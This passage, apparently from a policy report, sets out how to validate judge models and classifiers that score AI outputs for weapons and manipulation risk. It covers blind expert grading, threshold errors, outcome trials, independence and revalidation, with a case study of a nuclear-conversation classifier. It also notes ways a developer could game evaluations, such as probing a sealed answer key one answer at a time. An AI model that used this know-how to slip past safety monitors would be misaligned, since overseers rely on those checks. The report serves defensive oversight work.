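Some mistakes are too rare to find even in an enriched sample, so experts would also write test items in pairs. One answer in each pair is fluent and detailed but contains an error that makes it fail, and the other is brief but works, like the two answers about cider. An evaluator that rewards style will score the flawed answer higher. For manipulation, a pair could be two long chat histories that repeat the same remark about an absent sister, one at an ordinary rate and the other far more often. The pairs don't represent any known share of real outputs, so the validator would report their results separately and leave them out of the weighted estimates.

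The developer must never see the final test items. The Network's rule of thumb is to use 70 to 80 per cent of the items for tuning and keep 20 to 30 per cent for the final test. But a quarter of the sample above would contain only about 76 harmful outputs, so all 2,000 outputs should go to the final test and the developer should tune the evaluator on other material.

### 3. Use experts who don't know the score

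A validation needs at least two experts to assess each output separately, without knowing which model wrote it or how the judge model scored it. Experts who see the judge model's score may be swayed by it, and a single expert's judgement may be unusual.

The Amazon study provides a model for handling disagreement. Gupta and colleagues added another expert to the usual four when scores differed by at least 3 points on an 11-point scale, or by at least 30 percentage points on an estimate of likelihood. They then averaged all the scores.

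Three changes would make this design better suited to checking an evaluator. First, a validation of a threshold decision should also call in the adjudicator whenever the experts' scores fall on opposite sides of the cut-off, however small the gap between them. Suppose a plan counts as workable at 5 or above. Under the current trigger, experts who give it 4 and 6 disagree about the verdict but don't trigger a review, while experts who give it 7 and 10 do trigger one, although both think the plan works.

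Averaging can also produce a score that nobody gave. If two experts give a plan 2 and 8 and the adjudicator gives it 8, the average is 6. It would be better for the adjudicator to read both experts' reasons and decide between them, while the validator keeps the original scores on record.

The experts therefore need to give reasons. A one-line explanation would help show whether the judge model had missed a fault, misapplied the rubric or detected something the expert hadn't. Gupta and colleagues told their experts to take missing or wrong steps into account but not to list them, which saves time when the aim is to compare groups of plans. For manipulation, where several readings of a conversation may be reasonable, the form should also allow "maybe" as an answer.

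The validator should publish how much the experts disagreed, so that readers can compare the judge model's errors with that disagreement. With three experts, the validator can measure how far each expert's score is from the average of the other two, and then how far the judge model's score is from the same averages. The share of outputs that needed an adjudicator is also useful, but Gupta and colleagues don't report it.

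### 4. Report errors near the threshold

An evaluator can have an average offset of zero and still be badly wrong where it matters. Suppose experts and a judge model score 250 bread recipes from 0 to 10, and a recipe passes at 5:

| Experts' score | Recipes | Average offset |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 100 | −0.5 |
| 4 to 6 | 50 | +1.2 |
| 7 to 10 | 100 | −0.1 |
| **All** | **250** | **0.0** |

The correlation could also be high, because the judge model easily distinguishes terrible recipes from excellent ones, but many recipes that deserve a 4 would still pass. If the gaps for individual recipes typically vary by about 2 points, 50 recipes are enough to estimate that the middle offset is between about 0.6 and 1.8.

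A small grading error can change whether a model reaches a capability threshold. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.802 and 0.872 on the two long virology tasks where Anthropic's threshold for notable capability is 0.80. If the automated grader scored the first task half a percentage point too high, the correct score was below the threshold. Anthropic reported the highest result from several versions of the model, which is a cautious way to look for danger but also makes a score more likely to reach the threshold by chance.

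A full report would give the sensitivity, specificity and offset near the cut-off for every family of target models, each with an uncertainty interval. Dubois and colleagues' statistical method can estimate several of these biases together if experts have graded enough outputs from each family.

### 5. Anchor the scores to outcomes

Experts and a judge model can both rate a text as useful for causing harm even though nobody could use it. The only way to rule out this shared error is to see what happens when people act on the texts.

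For weapons assistance, researchers could test the evaluator's scores with harmless laboratory tasks. They would randomly assign beginners either high-scoring or low-scoring protocols, then physically check whether the experiments worked. Unlike in an uplift trial, every participant would get a protocol, so the result would show whether the scores predict success.

If 30 per cent of people succeeded with low-scoring protocols and 50 per cent with high-scoring ones, a trial would need about 90 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That is about 180 people in total, slightly more than the 153 in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. Trained technicians could also attempt some of the same protocols. If they succeeded where beginners failed, the evaluator would be measuring only whether a protocol is correct, not whether a beginner can use it.

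Some outcomes can come from existing experiments. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, gave Anthropic 1,000 unpublished variants of the protein shell of a harmless virus. Models had to predict which ones would assemble properly, and software compared their predictions with laboratory measurements, without a judge model. But the test covers one narrow skill, and Anthropic calls it a "necessary but insufficient" early indicator of the ability to predict the properties of new viral shells.

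Longer tasks can reveal differences that narrow tests miss. Claude Opus 5 did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on Anthropic's automated biology tests. The company then gave both models a 24-hour project to design 30 proteins that attach to one target but not to a very similar one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. Opus 5 tried twice and delivered 17 unranked designs in one attempt and none in the other, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work. Three runs are too few to measure the difference, but a validation made up only of short tasks would not have shown it.

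For manipulation, researchers would have to follow people who agree to share their full chat histories. At the start, after a month and after six months, participants could answer questions about their beliefs and how often they see friends and family. The evaluator and the experts would grade the histories without seeing those answers.

Suppose the evaluator flags 100 of 2,000 participants, and 35 per cent of the flagged people later see less of their families, compared with 20 per cent of the others. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance. It would show that the flags predict reduced family contact, but not that the chatbot caused it, because people who are already drifting away from their families may talk to chatbots differently. To test whether the chatbot was the cause, researchers would have to assign versions of it at random, as Kirk and colleagues did. They would also have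 to step in if someone was coming to serious harm, so even a good study would provide little evidence about the worst cases.

### 6. Secure independence

If the developer chooses the items, pays the graders and decides what to publish, it can turn a poor result into a good one at any of those points without anyone lying.

The validator should choose the items and the experts. The developer can pay for the validation, but it should pay a fixed fee before the results are known, ideally through a body that works with several developers. The developer should be able to ask for hazardous details to be removed before publication, but not to remove the sensitivity, the offset, the number of items or any finding that the evaluator failed.

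Each validation should also be registered publicly before it starts, because otherwise a developer could commission several and publish only the best. An evaluator with a 20 per cent chance of passing by luck has a 49 per cent chance of passing at least once in three attempts.

### A classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons

Independent validation is hardest to arrange when the law forbids experts from sharing what they know. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear stockpile, and Anthropic faced this problem when they built a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons.

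Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that NNSA began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a leading AI model in a top secret environment. After a year of these tests, NNSA wrote a list of signs that separate worrying conversations from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy, at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it.

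Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, then generated hundreds of artificial test prompts from examples NNSA had supplied. Using artificial prompts meant NNSA didn't have to reveal secrets and Anthropic didn't have to reveal users' conversations. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the labels were right. They repeated this cycle to improve the classifier.

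In the published test, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. It was right about 96.2 per cent of all the prompts. These three figures fit together only if about 73 per cent of the prompts were harmful:

overall accuracy = 1 − 0.052 × share of harmful prompts = 0.962

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the test used more than 300 prompts. If there were exactly 300, about 219 would have been harmful and 81 harmless. Having no false positives among 81 harmless prompts is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 3.6 per cent. If 100 of 100,000 real conversations about nuclear subjects were worrying, a classifier with that rate would catch about 95 of them and wrongly flag about 3,600 others. The true rate may be far lower, but this test was too small to show it.

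The procedure also lacked some of the protections described above. NNSA's staff saw the classifier's results when they confirmed the labels, so their review was not blind. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), Anthropic used the artificial prompts both to train the classifier and to test it. If the training and test prompts were variations on the same examples, the classifier would do better on the test than on new prompts.

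Real conversations did prove harder to classify. When events in the Middle East led people to ask about nuclear weapons, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about the news. A second automated step, which summarises flagged conversations in groups, identified them as harmless. The classifier also flagged prompts from Anthropic's testers, who didn't know it was running. Anthropic says the classifier works well on real conversations but gives no error rates for them.

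Because the list of signs and the test prompts are not public, outsiders can check little beyond the arithmetic and can't judge whether the list and prompts cover the conversations that matter. The most serious gap may involve classified information that Anthropic can't see either. If the clearest sign of a weapons project is classified, it would be missing from both the list and the test, and the classifier could miss every case of it and still score 94.8 per cent. NNSA could look for this gap by running the classifier on secret prompts in a secure environment and publishing only the number of misses.

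The test supports a limited claim about screening, since government experts checked the labels and the classifier did well on clear examples. It doesn't show whether a flagged conversation would have given anyone uplift.

### Who should hold the test items

| | Government | Cleared third party | Sealed answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the answers | Officials and government scientists | A few outside experts with security clearance | Only the organisation that holds the key |
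| Best suited to | Classified knowledge | Comparing several developers on the same items | Questions with short or measurable answers |
| Main weakness | Slow pace and political disputes | A shortage of cleared experts, and dependence on fees | Little use for long, open-ended advice |

Only a government can hold certain nuclear knowledge, and it may also have suitable computers. In June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud environment for secret data, developed with Amazon Web Services. NNSA presented it as part of its own modernisation, not as a place to test companies' models, but a similar environment could hold test items. Speed is a bigger problem. In FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*, the head of the agency says it can't keep up with industry if procurement cycles still take five to seven years.

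Politics can also interrupt the work. In early 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over its military use. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quotes an NNSA spokesperson saying the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with the company. A validation that only one agency can run may stop for reasons unrelated to safety. A government that buys a company's models or is in dispute with it also isn't a neutral judge of them.

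A cleared third party could continue working during such a dispute if it kept its contracts and clearances. It could also use the same items for every developer, which would make results comparable. But the government decides who gets clearance, and an organisation that earns most of its income from a few AI companies has a reason not to upset them. Funding from several sources would make it less dependent on those companies.

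With a sealed answer key, the developer submits its outputs and receives only scores. Dyno's test worked this way and allowed only one submission of predictions per attempt. Without that limit, a developer might change one answer at a time and see whether the score rose. Whoever holds the key can also publish a digital fingerprint of it in advance, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the key. A sealed key works well for measured results, such as whether a protein assembles. For a long plan, no key can list every good answer, so the holder would also need its own experts.

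These arrangements can be combined. A government could hold the classified items, a third party could run the blind grading for everything else, and sealed keys could cover the questions that have measurable answers.

### 7. Revalidate after changes

A validation describes one version of an evaluator applied to certain target models. Using the result after something has changed risks repeating the error described for borrowed calibrations. How much work is necessary depends on what has changed:

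| What changed | What to redo |
|---|---|
| Target model | Get new expert labels for a sample of its outputs |
| Judge model | Rerun it on the stored outputs and compare it with the old labels, then check a small new sample |
| Wording of the rubric or instructions | The same as for a new judge model |
| Definition of harm, or the threshold | Get new expert labels, because the old ones answer a different question |
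| Users or events in the world | Have people read a sample of recent flags and recent outputs that passed |

A new judge model takes less work to check than a new target model, because experts have already labelled the stored outputs. But a developer that tries twenty judge models on the same outputs will probably choose one that does well on them by chance, so the validator should replace some of the outputs each time.

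The Network recommends numbering the versions of an evaluation so that readers can trace each result to the exact version that produced it. The first number changes when the design changes significantly, the second for smaller adjustments, and the third for bug fixes. A validator could require full revalidation when the first number changes, a partial check when the second does, and a rerun on stored outputs when the third does.

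Changes can also happen without the developer's knowledge. The Network warns that companies that host a model may alter how they run it, which can change its behaviour. Rerunning the judge model on 50 stored outputs every month would catch a large shift at almost no cost.

The validation should also set rules for when the evaluator has to pass an output to a person. Reasonable triggers would include:

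- the score is closer to the cut-off than the evaluator's typical error
- repeated gradings of the same output fall on both sides of the cut-off
- the judge model refuses to grade the output or returns nothing
- the output is much longer than those in the validation, or on a different subject or in a different language

None of these would catch a confident mistake, so people should also read a random sample of the outputs that passed. Any second automated step needs the same check. The summarising step for the nuclear classifier correctly dismissed conversations about the news, but somebody still has to check that it isn't also dismissing real threats.

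### An example budget

The following illustrative budget assumes that an expert can grade an output in 15 minutes and that 15 per cent of outputs need an adjudicator.

| Work | Quantity | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agree the claim, pass marks and rubric | – | 80 |
| Grade the enriched sample | 2,000 outputs × 2 experts × 15 minutes | 1,000 |
| Settle disagreements | 300 outputs × 20 minutes | 100 |
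| Write the matched pairs | 60 pairs × 1 hour | 60 |
| Grade the matched pairs | 120 answers × 2 experts × 15 minutes | 60 |
| **Total** | | **1,300** |

Ten experts working 35 hours a week would finish in just under four weeks. At $150 an hour, their time would cost $195,000. Grading 15,000 random outputs twice would take 7,500 hours. The total depends heavily on output length. If each output took an hour to grade, the enriched sample alone would need 4,000 hours. The budget leaves out the laboratory trial and the follow-up study, which mainly require participants, equipment and time.

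### Cost

One company has already paid for expert grading on a similar scale, although critics may object that few organisations could afford it. In the Amazon study, at least four experts assessed each of about 709 complete plans, for a total of more than 2,800 assessments.

Developers also don't need the whole programme for every use. To rank ten models, two experts could grade 30 outputs from each in about 150 hours. The full programme is for evaluators whose scores could determine whether a company releases a model or strengthens its safeguards.

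Gupta and colleagues suggest cutting costs by having an AI system give preliminary scores for human experts to check. They warn that this would need careful comparison with fully human grading to avoid systematic bias. The approach would be sensible once an evaluator has been validated, but it would be a poor way to do the validation because the experts would see the scores they were supposed to test. Having the experts grade fewer outputs would be safer, since that makes the result less precise without biasing it.

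### Release schedules

Four weeks of grading is too long for most releases. SecureBio had 18 days between getting access to GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its final report. Anthropic ran only automated tests for chemical and biological risks on Claude Opus 5, with no expert red-teaming or trials with people, because it judged the model no more capable than Mythos 5.

Most of the work can happen between releases, though. The validator can build the item bank, train the experts and test the evaluator on existing models. When a new target model arrives, two experts could grade 200 of its outputs in a combined 100 hours, and ten people could do the same work in a day and a half.

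A check of that size would detect a large change in the offset but provide much weaker evidence about sensitivity. If the sample contained 30 harmful outputs and the evaluator caught them all, its true miss rate could still be almost 10 per cent. A developer that needs stronger evidence would have to wait for it or let experts make the decision.

Laboratory trials and six-month studies will always be about older models. They can still show whether an evaluator's scores are at all related to what people do, and a developer can allow for the delay by sending more borderline cases to experts. If the new model's outputs are very different from those in the trial, the old result may have little bearing on them.

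### Hazardous knowledge

Every validation shows dangerous material to more people. If experts graded 2,000 outputs by how well they would work, the graded set would be more useful to an attacker than the ungraded one, because the grades identify the best advice. Somebody could also use the grades to train a more dangerous model.

The *AI-Nuclear Workstream* of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, publishes material on nuclear risks only after domain experts have reviewed it, because the material could contain hazardous information or draw attention to the subject. A validator could follow the same rule and publish its statistics while keeping the test items secret, since sensitivity, offset and expert disagreement reveal almost nothing about how to make a weapon.

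Several precautions would reduce the risk further. Validators can develop and publish their methods using harmless tasks. Each expert can see only part of the collection, and the graded outputs can stay on computers without internet access. The developer can receive error rates and descriptions of the kinds of mistakes its evaluator makes, but not the items that revealed them. Withholding the items makes the evaluator harder to fix, because a developer learns less from being told that it "overrates plans with a missing step" than from reading the plans.

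A few subjects may be too sensitive to share with even a small group of outside experts. A government could then do the whole validation itself and publish the sample size, the error rates and who did the grading. Outsiders would have to take those figures on trust, as they do with the nuclear classifier.
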